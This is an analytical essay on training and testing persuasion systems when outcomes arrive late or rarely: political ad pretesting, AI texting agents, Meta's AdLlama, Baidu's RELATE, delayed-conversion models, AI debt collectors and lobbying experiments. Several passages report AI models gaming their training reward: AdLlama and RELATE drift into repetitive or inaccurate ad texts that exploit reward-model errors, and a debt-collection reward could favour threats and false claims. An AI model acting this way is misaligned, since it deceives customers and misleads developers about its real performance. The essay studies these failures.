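If early effects don't carry over to election day, a campaign that tests its messages in August could choose among them using results that have little to do with November. Somewhat more encouragingly, Working America used its early experiments to find groups of voters who responded to canvassing, and then concentrated on those groups. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in a brief for campaigns, report that in one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with ordinary targeting. Working America thus completed a second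 round of learning within one election.

However, the evidence for that gain is weaker than the rest of Kalla and Broockman's work. They estimated the effect of the retargeted canvassing without random assignment, by comparing changes in opinion between people the canvassers reached and people they did not. Of the four estimates for presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina, only one was statistically significant (2.75 points, with an interval from 0.30 to 5.20), and two were slightly negative.

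### Advertisements chosen by survey

Campaigns usually use surveys to decide which of several advertisements to run. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every relevant test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a commercial testing platform. The 146 experiments included 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service announcement, such as one on texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

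The archive is complete, so it avoids the problem of campaigns publishing only their successes. Four of the paper's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but academics with no such interest analysed the data.

| Races | Average effect on stated vote (points) | Standard deviation of true effects across advertisements (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Below the presidency, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
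| Below the presidency, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 2018 standard deviation comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the 1.5 in the article's text. The advertisements differ a good deal in relative terms, since one a standard deviation better than average is about 50% more persuasive.

Campaigns cannot easily predict which advertisements will work best. Research assistants rated each video's tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts, among other things. Only one of 39 comparisons found that a feature had a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every type of election where it was tested. That feature was the advertisement's pushiness, which was tested only for 2020 and predicted opinions of the candidate but not stated votes. By contrast, Hewitt and colleagues note that some strategies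 for getting people to vote have worked repeatedly across experiments. This may be partly because turnout researchers can check each strategy against official records, but reminding a supporter to vote is probably also simpler than changing someone's mind.

Campaigns have responded by testing more. Swayable worked in 6 of the 30 most competitive House races in 2018 and in 20 of 36 in 2022. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, the company claims that it ran tests in 2025 for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

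No one knows whether the advertisements that do best in these tests also win more votes. Hewitt and colleagues assume that each advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and election day, an assumption that to their knowledge "has never been tested". They cite O'Keefe's finding that messages that do better on quick measures usually also do better at changing behaviour. They also reanalysed studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better in the first test tended to do better in the second. But both tests measured opinions straight after viewing, so they cannot show whether some advertisements' effects last longer than others'.

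A direct test would be extremely expensive. The researchers use estimates of television advertising's effects to calculate that effects in the field are about a hundredth of those in the survey. For races below the presidency in 2020, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average would then raise the vote by 0.005 percentage points more than an average one. Detecting that difference would take 1.6 billion people in each group, even if researchers could see their ballots. If repeated viewing made the difference ten times larger, the test would still need 16 million per group.

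The value of pretesting depends heavily on the untested assumption that survey effects predict how advertisements will rank on election day. Hewitt and colleagues simulate a Senate campaign that has $5 million for advertising and gains one vote for every $200, or 25,000 votes in all. If it spends the optimal share of its budget on tests, around 10–13%, it gains about 15,000 more. Their simulation allows for sampling error in the tests but otherwise treats survey effects as a perfect predictor of the ranking. The formula for selection by a proxy gives a rough estimate of the gain when the prediction is imperfect. If the true correlation between survey effects and election-day effects were 0.5 and the campaign spent the same amount on tests, the extra votes would fall to about 6,000. If it were 0.18, the correlation between opinions and signatures in the larger petition study, the votes gained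 from better advertisements would barely offset those lost by spending less on airing them.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns for the November 2026 midterms have begun to use AI agents without this kind of evidence. Marty Santalucia told CBS News that his firm, Vector Political, had sent over 3 million texts this cycle, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts. Vector has trained its agent to "deep canvass", which means listening at length and without judgement. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that field experiments have found that human deep canvassers can durably change entrenched attitudes. That finding does not establish whether software can do the same by text.

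Vector's figures are a vendor's claims about engagement, not measurements of votes. No randomised trial linking an AI texting agent to validated turnout or precinct results appears to have been published. Even a campaign that randomised its texts this autumn would have to wait to measure their effect on turnout, because states take weeks or months to update their voter records.

Follow-up calls by the campaign would complicate such a trial. Ace Parsi's team in West Virginia told CBS News that it plans to have human phone bankers call people after they have chatted with its agent. Parsi has already phoned voters whom the software rated as strongly opposed to him. If only people who had talked with the agent received these calls, the trial would measure the combined effect of the chat and the call.

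The low response rate also determines which designs are practical. Suppose a conversation raises a person's chance of voting by 5 percentage points, each of Vector's texts went to a different person, and the text itself has no effect on people who ignore it. The average effect over everyone texted is then:

5 points × 35,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 0.06 points

With turnout near 50%, a trial that compared everyone texted with everyone not texted would need 11 to 12 million people in each group. The Progressive Turnout Project's very large postcard trial had 5.3 million voters in total, less than a quarter of the number needed across both groups (Progressive Turnout Project and The Movement Cooperative, *Optimizing Two Waves of People-Powered Postcards*, 2023). Dividing the result by the response rate turns the 0.06 points back into 5, but it multiplies the standard error by the same factor, so the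 estimate is no more precise.

A placebo design needs far fewer people. The agent would send everyone the same first text, and people who replied would be randomly assigned to a conversation about the election or about something else. The campaign would need about 1,600 conversations in each group. At Vector's response rate, that would take around 270,000 texts, less than a tenth of the number the firm has already sent.

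A five-point effect may be optimistic. Working America's in-person canvassing in North Carolina in 2016 raised turnout by nearly 2 points, which Kalla and Broockman describe as better than average for canvassing. Detecting a 2-point effect with the placebo design would require 10,000 conversations in each group, which Vector could still provide. Comparing everyone texted with everyone not texted would require more than 70 million people in each group.

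The placebo design measures only what the conversation adds for people who reply. Both groups receive the opening text, so the comparison would miss any harm the text does among the 99% who never answer. A survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch gives some reason to suspect such harm. They described various kinds of political outreach to 3,600 people in the United States and Britain. Participants judged contact from an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner and more of a threat to their freedom, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it. But they only imagined the contact, and their disapproval does not mean that they would vote differently. A campaign could check for harm by also sending nothing to a random group of voters, but it would then need millions of people again.

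Measuring vote choice is harder still. Randomising by precinct dilutes the effect in the same way. Under the earlier assumptions about precinct results, detecting a 0.06-point effect on vote share would take about 46,000 precincts in each group, roughly ten times the number in Pons's entire study. A campaign would instead have to ask people how they voted and hope that those who had talked with its agent answered as honestly as those in the placebo group.

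A developer could, in principle, use validated turnout to improve an agent. If Vector had randomly divided its 35,000 conversations among eight versions of its agent, each version would have had about 4,400, enough to detect a difference of 3 points in turnout between any two versions. But a conversation with a trained human canvasser raises turnout by only about 2 points in total, so most real differences between versions would be too small to detect, and the firm could not try again until the next election.

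## Advertising and sales systems that learn from clicks and purchases

An online shop can test a new message on any day and, unlike a political campaign, can usually look up what each customer did next. Advertising platforms have long used such records to choose which advertisements to show, and now also use them to train language models that write advertisements. These systems show how developers handle an outcome that is late and rare but is eventually recorded.

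### How Meta trained AdLlama on clicks

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser writes a text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, imitated a curated set of advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a newer model, AdLlama, on the results of past advertisements:

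1. They collected advertisements for which people had written several texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Each text had at least 2,000 views.
2. They paired texts from the same advertisement and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one. This gave about 7 million pairs.
3. They trained a reward model to give each text a score r, so that the probability that text A beats text B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
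4. A language model with 7 billion parameters then wrote new texts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise a combined score:

combined score = reward − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the starting model. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write overly long texts. Jiang and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

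The penalties did not fully prevent the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. After a certain point in training, scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The team therefore chose a version from partway through training, using a small number of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data.

The reward model picked the better text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Part of the reason this figure is low is that the click data used to decide which text was better are noisy. A text with 2,000 views and a click-through rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8. If two such texts have true rates that differ by 10%, the better one will get fewer clicks about 29% of the time. A model that picked the truly better text in two out of three such pairs would match the click data only 57% of the time. Many texts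 had more than 2,000 views, which makes their comparisons more reliable.

The pairs may also contain some confounding, because Meta's software favours the version that attracts the most engagement rather than simply splitting the audience at random between the texts. If two versions reached different kinds of people, part of the difference in clicks came from the audience.

In a randomised trial from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. Click-through rates were about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%. Comparing total clicks and views without adjusting for the advertisers' earlier results gave a larger increase, from 3.04% to 3.44%. Training on clicks therefore probably raised click-through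 rates, but the size of the gain is uncertain even after ten weeks and 640,000 text variations.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more advertisements. This gave the delivery software more versions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from variety rather than better writing.

### Why Meta did not use purchases

In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues call the conversion rate the true goal and the click-through rate a proxy for it. They used clicks because conversions are so sparse that the conversion rate is much noisier.

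At the purchase rate of 0.02% used earlier to compare sample sizes, a text with 2,000 views would lead to 0.4 purchases on average. Two-thirds of such texts would have no purchases, and in 45% of pairs neither text would have any. Millions of comparisons would end in a tie, and most of the others would depend on a single sale.

The platform can also be more certain that its advertisement played some part in a click than in a purchase, because people often buy products without seeing an advertisement for them, but they have to see an advertisement to click on it.

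The cost of using clicks depends on what the extra visitors do. The number of purchases is:

purchases = views × click-through rate × purchases per click

The trial measured clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and variations, so it cannot show whether sales rose. A 6.7% increase in clicks raises purchases only if purchases per click fall by less than 6.3%. They might fall if an exaggerated promise attracts visitors who leave as soon as they see the product. If the additional visitors bought half as often as the others, purchases would rise by about 3.4%.

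AdLlama also went through only one round of training on historical data. Jiang and colleagues suggest training it further on the results of its own advertisements, so that it could learn from texts unlike any that people had written. Click data arrive quickly enough to repeat this many times a year.

### Text generators rewarded for predicted purchases

Some later text generators still rely on engagement. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite marketing texts, guided by critiques of earlier results. Its simulations measure the open rate, the share of people who open a message. With 30 candidate texts and a large enough audience, an adaptive test produced more opens per message than the best text written by a person. The test used Thompson sampling, which shows each text in proportion to the estimated probability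 that it is the best. Showing all 30 equally often gave little improvement over the average for texts written by people.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has used a reward closer to sales. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes search advertisements and is rewarded for the predicted share of views that lead to both a click and a conversion. A separate model makes this prediction from the search query and the advertisement's details and text, estimating clicks and conversions together. Because the two estimates share most of their calculations, plentiful click data can improve estimates of the rarer conversions.

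The text generator writes five texts for each query. Training makes a text more likely if its reward is above the average of the five, and less likely if it is below. All five respond to the same query, so a text gets no credit merely because the person searching was already keen to buy. But the predictor learned from past advertisements, and it may give high scores to phrases that sellers of popular products happen to use.

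Wang and colleagues added the rewards one at a time to see the effect of each. The table shows the results after 150 training steps. The conversion rates are the predictor's estimates, and the other two columns are scores where higher is better.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per view | Diversity | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
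| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus accuracy, relevance and compliance | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The same rewards, with some penalties assigned to individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

When the developers added the conversion reward without the later safeguards, the predicted conversion rate rose to 3.5 times its previous level, but the texts became more repetitive and less accurate or relevant. Real customers would probably not have bought 3.5 times as often because, as with AdLlama, the model had likely found texts whose conversion rates the predictor overestimated. Compared with this version, training with the full set of rewards kept the texts usable but reduced predicted conversions by more than half.

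In a live test, the finished system raised conversions per view by 9.19% over an old production model. A newer model that imitated successful advertisements had raised them by 5.25% over the same baseline, so reinforcement learning added about 3.7%, if the two figures are comparable. The paper's main text does not give the number of people in the test or define a conversion, which might be a purchase or just a completed enquiry form.

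RELATE shows that developers can train a text generator to encourage purchases even when most individual texts have too few sales to compare, provided they have a predictor that combines sales from many advertisements. Wang and colleagues also claim to address "delayed feedback", by which they mean a reward that arrives only at the end of a text. Their solution applies each penalty for a risky or overused phrase to the words that caused it. The more familiar delay, between a click and a sale, affects the predictor's training data.

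### Sales that have not arrived yet

Systems that choose which advertisement to show each person began using predicted conversions before text generators did. Meta reports that a ranking model it launched on Instagram in late 2025 increased conversions by 3% and click-through rates by 5% "for targeted users", but gives no details of the comparison. If the number of views did not change, clicks rose faster than conversions, and conversions per click fell by about 2%.

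Purchase data is easier to use for choosing an audience than for choosing a text, because purchase rates vary much more between people than between texts. Someone who searched for tents yesterday may be many times more likely to buy a tent than the average person. By Lehr's rule, detecting that one group buys twice as often as another, 0.04% of the time instead of 0.02%, takes about 120,000 views per group. Detecting a 6.7% difference in purchase rate between two texts takes 18 million views per text.

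Ranking systems still have to deal with late sales. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) notes that a sale can come hours or days after the click, or not at all. If a platform counts everyone who has not yet bought as a failure, it underestimates the conversion rate, especially for its newest advertisements. Waiting a month for complete records means that its estimates describe last month's products and customers.

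Olivier Chapelle proposed a solution in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out its two parts. The first is a logistic model that gives the probability p that a click will ever lead to a conversion. The second says when the conversion will arrive if there is one, using an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that the average delay is 1/λ. Both p and λ depend on features of the advertisement and the person. The two parts together give the probability of each possible record:

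conversion after d days: p × λe^(−λd)

no conversion after a days: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The second line adds the people who will never buy to those who have not bought yet but will. Fitting the model means finding the values that make all the records together most probable. Suppose that 10% of clicks eventually lead to a sale, after five days on average.

| Days since the click | Share of clicks with a recorded sale | Chance that a click without a sale will still lead to one |
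|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 0.03% |

A missing sale one day after a click is almost no evidence about whether the person will buy, but after 15 days it is strong evidence that they won't. The model gives the missing sale more weight as time passes, so the platform can start learning from a click immediately, without choosing a date on which to count it as a failure.

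Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that real delays often rise and fall periodically instead of following an exponential curve. They replace that curve with a flexible one learned from the data. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, by Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google (2021), deals with clicks that lead to several purchases, and with delays that differ between advertisers and change over time.

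A recent successor comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, keep Chapelle's division between whether a sale will happen and when, but learn the two parts from different data. One hour after each click, the system records whether a sale has happened and uses that record to update its estimate of whether people buy within 30 days. Later sales update only its estimate of the delay. This matters because few sales after an hour could mean either that few people will buy or that buyers are slow:

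sales within an hour = sales within 30 days × share of those sales that arrive within an hour

The delays seen in newly arrived sales can also be misleading. If a campaign started yesterday, all its sales so far came quickly, even if its typical customer takes much longer to decide. Li and colleagues correct for this by counting how many likely buyers clicked at each earlier time.

A test of TWICE used 174 million clicks, of which 0.64%, or about 1.1 million, led to a conversion within 30 days. The test compared TWICE with a simple model that used only the one-hour records and an ideal model that was given every 30-day outcome in advance. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks buyers above non-buyers, TWICE closed 73% of the gap between the simple and ideal models. In a live test on a tenth of Kuaishou's traffic, TWICE raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%.

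The system updates itself every hour, but the live test took more than five weeks because Li and colleagues ran it for eight days and then waited until every click was 30 days old. Predicting late outcomes lets a system keep learning in the meantime, but finding out whether its predictions improved those outcomes still requires waiting for them.

The method also needs many past clicks with known outcomes, and delays that stay fairly stable. Campaigns have no comparable record for vote choice, and they don't get early results gradually that they could use to estimate how people who saw last week's message will vote.

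### Whether the advertisement caused the sale

A system can predict purchases very well and still be poor at persuasion. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of buying a tent without seeing an advertisement and a 10.1% chance after seeing one. Another person's chance rises from 1% to 2%. A system that targets likely buyers will show the advertisement to the first person, although showing it to people like the second would produce ten times as many additional sales.

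eBay ran into this problem with its search advertising. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis describe experiments in which the company switched its advertisements off. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements next to searches for its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results. People who typed "eBay" were going there anyway. Every one of those paid clicks was real, and many led to purchases, but the advertisements had almost no effect on sales.

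eBay switched off its Google advertisements for other search terms in randomly chosen regions. New and infrequent customers bought more when they saw the advertisements, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, whose purchases did not change. The average return was −63%, whereas an analysis of ordinary sales and spending records had suggested a return of more than 1,600%. A system trained on eBay's recorded conversions would have learned to target frequent customers.

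Better statistical adjustment does not reliably solve the problem. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer took 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook and tried to reproduce the experiments' results without the control groups. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, far more than an advertiser would normally have. For late outcomes such as purchases, the experiments showed a median increase of 5%, while the better of their two methods estimated 24% and the other 64%. For early outcomes such as page views, the experiments showed 29%, and the two methods estimated 83% and 173%.

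Gordon and colleagues conclude that these methods could not reliably estimate the effects of individual campaigns. A developer therefore cannot assume that the methods overstate every campaign's effect by the same factor, which would still make them useful for ranking campaigns. The study's experiments also suggest that advertisements change early outcomes more than purchases, though the comparison is rough because different campaigns measured different outcomes.

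The live tests of new advertising systems do not fully avoid this problem, even though they use random assignment. Kuaishou's test counted conversions that the company could match to an ad click. If the new system was better at finding people who were about to buy anyway, matched conversions would rise even if total sales did not. The conversion figures from Meta and Baidu have the same problem. To rule this out, a company would need to withhold the ads from some people at random and count all purchases in both groups.

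Such experiments need a lot of data, as Lewis and Rao's trials showed. By Lehr's rule, detecting a 5% increase in purchases takes about 6,400 purchases in each group. Testing whether the increase is 5 percentage points larger for one half of customers than for the other takes about four times as many. A large platform can collect that many for its biggest advertisers. For most others, it has enough data to learn who buys but too little to learn whom the advertisement persuades.

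### AI debt collectors judged by the money they bring in

Success is easier to measure in debt collection because the lender knows what each borrower owes, when they pay and how much. The lender can also randomly assign who phones each borrower. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) compared AI and human callers on how much money late borrowers repaid.

The AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers. People who took over from the AI six days after the missed payment closed much, but not all, of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers who had spoken only to people, and were more likely to miss later payments. One possible reason that Choi and colleagues give is that the AI was less able to get borrowers to make promises that felt binding.

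In this case, the callers who brought in more money in the first days also did better over a year. Payments in the first week would therefore have been a useful signal for training a lender's AI, at least for comparing AI callers with human callers. The study does not show whether early payments would also correctly rank two similar versions of an AI caller.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the donation study, in which AI outperformed professional fundraisers, because the tasks were different. Borrowers had to pay with their own money during an unwelcome phone call, while donors were asked in a text chat to give from a bonus. The borrower study also tested only one calling system, so it does not establish what a current language model could do with the same borrowers.

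Debt collection meets most of Wei's conditions for easy checking because payments are objective, vary in amount and often arrive within days, and a large lender has many late borrowers at once. A lender could therefore train an AI caller on money received rather than on proxies such as opinions or clicks. A reward based only on early payments would also favour threats and false claims if they worked, since complaints and lost customers come later.

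### Purchases inside chatbots

Shopping inside a chatbot removes much of the delay between a persuasive message and a sale. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let American users of ChatGPT buy goods from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. OpenAI said the product results were unsponsored and sellers would pay it a fee for each completed purchase. With such a system, one company can record the chatbot's messages, the customer's replies and any purchase, often within minutes.

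Purchases should also be more common in shopping conversations than among people who merely see an advertisement, because someone who asks a chatbot to compare tents is already thinking of buying one. If 2% of these conversations ended in a purchase, detecting a 6.7% relative increase in that rate would take about 175,000 conversations for each version of the chatbot. An ordinary advertisement with a purchase rate of 0.02% would need about a hundred times as many views. The operator of a popular chatbot could run this test often and use the purchase itself as the reward.

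A conversation may also have larger effects than a short text, which would further reduce the required number. The persuasive chatbots in the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues had large effects on which books people chose, but the researchers paid for the books, so the experiment does not show how much more of their own money people would spend.

A company can randomly assign customers to different versions of the chatbot to learn which one sells more through the company's checkout. It cannot tell from its own records whether customers bought more in total or moved their purchases from another shop.

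Some important results also come after the payment. Customers return goods, cancel subscriptions or decide not to use the chatbot again. A reward given at checkout would not reflect these results, just as a rating given straight after a political conversation does not reflect whether the opinion lasts. The company could subtract returned goods from the reward, but it would then have to wait until the return period ended or predict returns the way advertising platforms predict late sales.

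### Small purchases and large ones

Most of this evidence concerns advertisements that reach very large audiences and products that many people buy within a month. For larger purchases, the word "conversion" can obscure whether a system is learning from sales or from earlier steps. Gigli and Stella (2024) use it for both a sale and a customer's first contact with a seller. A car dealer may count a request for a test drive as a conversion, and a bank may count a completed form. A system trained on these conversions learns from a proxy for purchases, though it may be a better one than a click.

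TWICE uses a waiting period of 30 days after the click and treats any later conversion as if it had never happened. This loses little for clothes or game downloads, but people often search for months before buying a house, so it would label many eventual buyers as non-buyers. A longer period would correct those labels, but the newest complete records would then be months old.

Rare purchases are a harder problem than delayed ones. Suppose a test needs 3,500 sales in each of two groups to detect a 6.7% increase in sales. An online bookshop might collect them in a day, while a builder that sells 100 houses a year would need 70 years. The builder could use enquiries and viewings as proxies, but it would have too few sales to check whether the messages that produced the most viewings also led to the most sales.

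A platform that carries advertisements for hundreds of builders could combine their sales data to learn which people are likely to buy a house and perhaps which general kinds of message help. It would learn much less about what to say to one family considering a particular house. Estate agents and private bankers face this problem with every client.

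## Decisions by small numbers of people in policy, investment and conflict

A company that wants a tax exemption may need to persuade one finance minister, who will decide once. There can be no control group with only one minister, so if she grants the exemption, the company may conclude that its arguments persuaded her even if she had already made up her mind.

A decision shared among more people is only a little easier to learn from. If a lobbyist briefed a random half of the 100 US senators before an evenly split vote, the smallest effect the lobbyist could reliably detect would be 4 × 0.5/√50, or 28 percentage points, by Lehr's rule. Adjusting for party would lower this to 12 points if party correlated with votes at 0.9, but with a correlation that strong, few senators would be open to persuasion.

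The reasons for a decision are often hidden too. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?*, it is very hard to tell whether one piece of information changed a legislator's vote, because legislators hear from staff, interest groups, constituents, journalists and one another. Butler and Miller (2022) write in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies connect lobbying with a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on it.

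People trying to influence a decision usually have rivals doing the same. The Progressive Policy Institute reviewed a study of lobbying in Washington from 1999 to 2002 and noted that greater resources did not guarantee success, partly because both sides were often well resourced. Policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, so a lobbyist who judged a campaign after two years might have given up too early.

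### Research findings presented to mayors

Brazil's mayors suit this kind of research unusually well because there are thousands of them and each has considerable power over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention in late 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came, and almost none of the others did.

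Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders, and reached 81% of them. In the control group, 32% said yes. Attending the session raised the share saying yes by 10.3 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues estimated this by comparing all the invited mayors with all the others and scaling up the difference to account for invited mayors who did not attend.

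The standard error of 5.3 points gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 20.7, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other findings make it more credible. Tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to exaggerate, gave almost the same answer, and the session had no effect on an unrelated policy, online procurement. Attendance also brought beliefs about the letters' effect significantly closer to the 12% increase in revenue the presenter had reported.

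Even this large study offers little help to a persuader trying to improve the session. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10.3 points, Hjort and colleagues would have needed about 3,800 municipalities, nearly all of the roughly 4,000 in Brazil with populations in the range they studied. Comparing two versions of the session, one half as effective as the other, would require about 15,000 municipalities, and Brazil has only 5,570 of any size. The convention also takes place only once every four years.

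Beliefs can be measured sooner than decisions. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed 764 officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Within minutes, the officials moved their estimates of the programme's effect about a third of the way to the study's figure on average, although about a quarter did not change theirs. A persuader might use such changes to choose among presentations, but the two experiments concerned different policies, so they cannot show whether that would work.

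For the reminder letters, Hjort and colleagues estimated that a one-percentage-point improvement in the accuracy of an official's belief raised adoption by about 8 points, with a standard error of 5. The estimate assumes that the session affected adoption only through beliefs about the letters' effect. Interviewers asked about beliefs and adoption in the same phone call, so the recorded beliefs could not have served as an early signal of adoption.

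The policy was easy to promote because reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, mayors wanted more tax revenue, and an organisation they trusted hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

### Experiments on legislators

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, measured actual votes in a legislature. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008, then gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

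New Mexico's legislature has 112 seats, so more than 10,000 interviews yielded decisions from at most 112 legislators. The finding would also be of limited use to someone trying to pass a particular bill, because accurate polling pushes legislators towards it in some districts and away from it in others.

Legislators talk to one another, so one who receives the poll may show it to a colleague in the control group. The two groups then become more alike and the experiment understates the effect. Experiments on scattered strangers mostly avoid this problem. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment in 2014, allowing for such sharing, and estimated the total effect at nearly twice what Butler and Nickerson had reported. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) then corrected a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close to one another in ideology. The corrected estimates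 were too uncertain to show that second-hand information had changed anyone's vote.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested ordinary lobbying in two state legislatures. Three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending bills, and the researchers recorded which legislators then publicly supported the bills by cosponsoring them or posting on Twitter. In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings to other legislators. The table shows effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

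| Experiment | Legislators | Messenger | Public support in control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% cosponsored | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Southern state, 2016 | The same 81 | Legislative staffer, in person | 16.3% cosponsored | +4.0 (3.1) |
| Northern state, 2016 | 210 | College's lobbyist, by email | 2.9% tweeted | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Northern state, 2017 | 206 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% tweeted | −0.9 (1.7) |
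| Northern state, 2018 | 196 | Head of a trade association, by email | None tweeted | 0.0 |

The citizen advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, yet the interval for his effect excludes an increase of more than about 3 points. The Twitter results are less informative because so few legislators tweeted. The first Twitter experiment depends on nine endorsements, six in the group without the lobbyist's research report and three in the group with it. Both groups had also received a request to tweet, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding the report.

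Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when the staffer provided it. Their estimate alone does not establish this, because its interval (−2.1 to 10.1) includes zero. The raw difference was over 10 points, but by chance the staffer received more than his share of two bills that were already popular. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found a rise of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more plausible.

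Each legislator in the first experiment could cosponsor any of 16 bills, which gave Camp and colleagues nearly 1,300 observations from 81 people. A lobbyist who works in one legislature for years could collect data the same way. But the lessons might apply only to those legislators and to cosponsorship, which is a proxy for passing a law. The lobbyists in the experiment also made their case late, when most of the bills' content was final. Lobbying may have more influence during drafting, when there is no public act to count.

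Small changes in setting may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions when they took a member of the legislator's staff to dinner, but not when they met the staff member in the capitol building. They attribute their own results more broadly to the "piranha problem", which is that party leaders, donors, reporters, constituents and lobbyists cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same decision. Most attempts to influence a decision must therefore have little effect, however good the message is.

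### Radio messages to rebel fighters

In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) studied broadcasts that urged members of the Lord's Resistance Army to defect. This armed group, led by Joseph Kony, has fought in Uganda and neighbouring countries since 1988. From 2008, a United Nations mission and several aid organisations built and expanded FM stations to reach its fighters. The stations played recordings about the amnesty for fighters who returned, and recorded appeals from parents and former fighters to come home.

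Nobody chose at random where to broadcast. A simple comparison of places with and without the messages could mislead, because organisations may build stations where the fighting is worst, or where it is calm enough to build. Armand and colleagues relied on hills instead. A ridge can block an FM signal in one valley while another valley at the same distance from the station gets it clearly. They divided the region into a grid and followed each square over time, which allows this comparison:

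effect = change in squares with good reception − change in squares with poor reception

Suppose attacks fell from 10 to 6 a year in squares with good reception and from 10 to 8 where hills blocked the signal. The fall of 2 in the blocked squares reflects other changes in the war, so the radio accounts for 2 of the 4 fewer attacks in the squares with good reception. Armand and colleagues also used places within range of several stations, where fighters were more likely to hear a message. The method assumes that the hills had no other effect on the war that changed over the same years. It would fail if, for example, government troops had moved onto high ground with good reception.

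According to the American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020), the broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 returns in the data, or about 14%, and prevented roughly 1,151 deaths. An extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1%.

This is good evidence that the broadcasts worked, but it would do little to help a station choose its next recording. There were around 40 extra returns a year across the whole region, and the estimates do not separate factual recordings from emotional ones. Failures are also hard to observe. The group killed people it suspected of disloyalty, so a station might learn about a fighter who came home but not about one who died trying.

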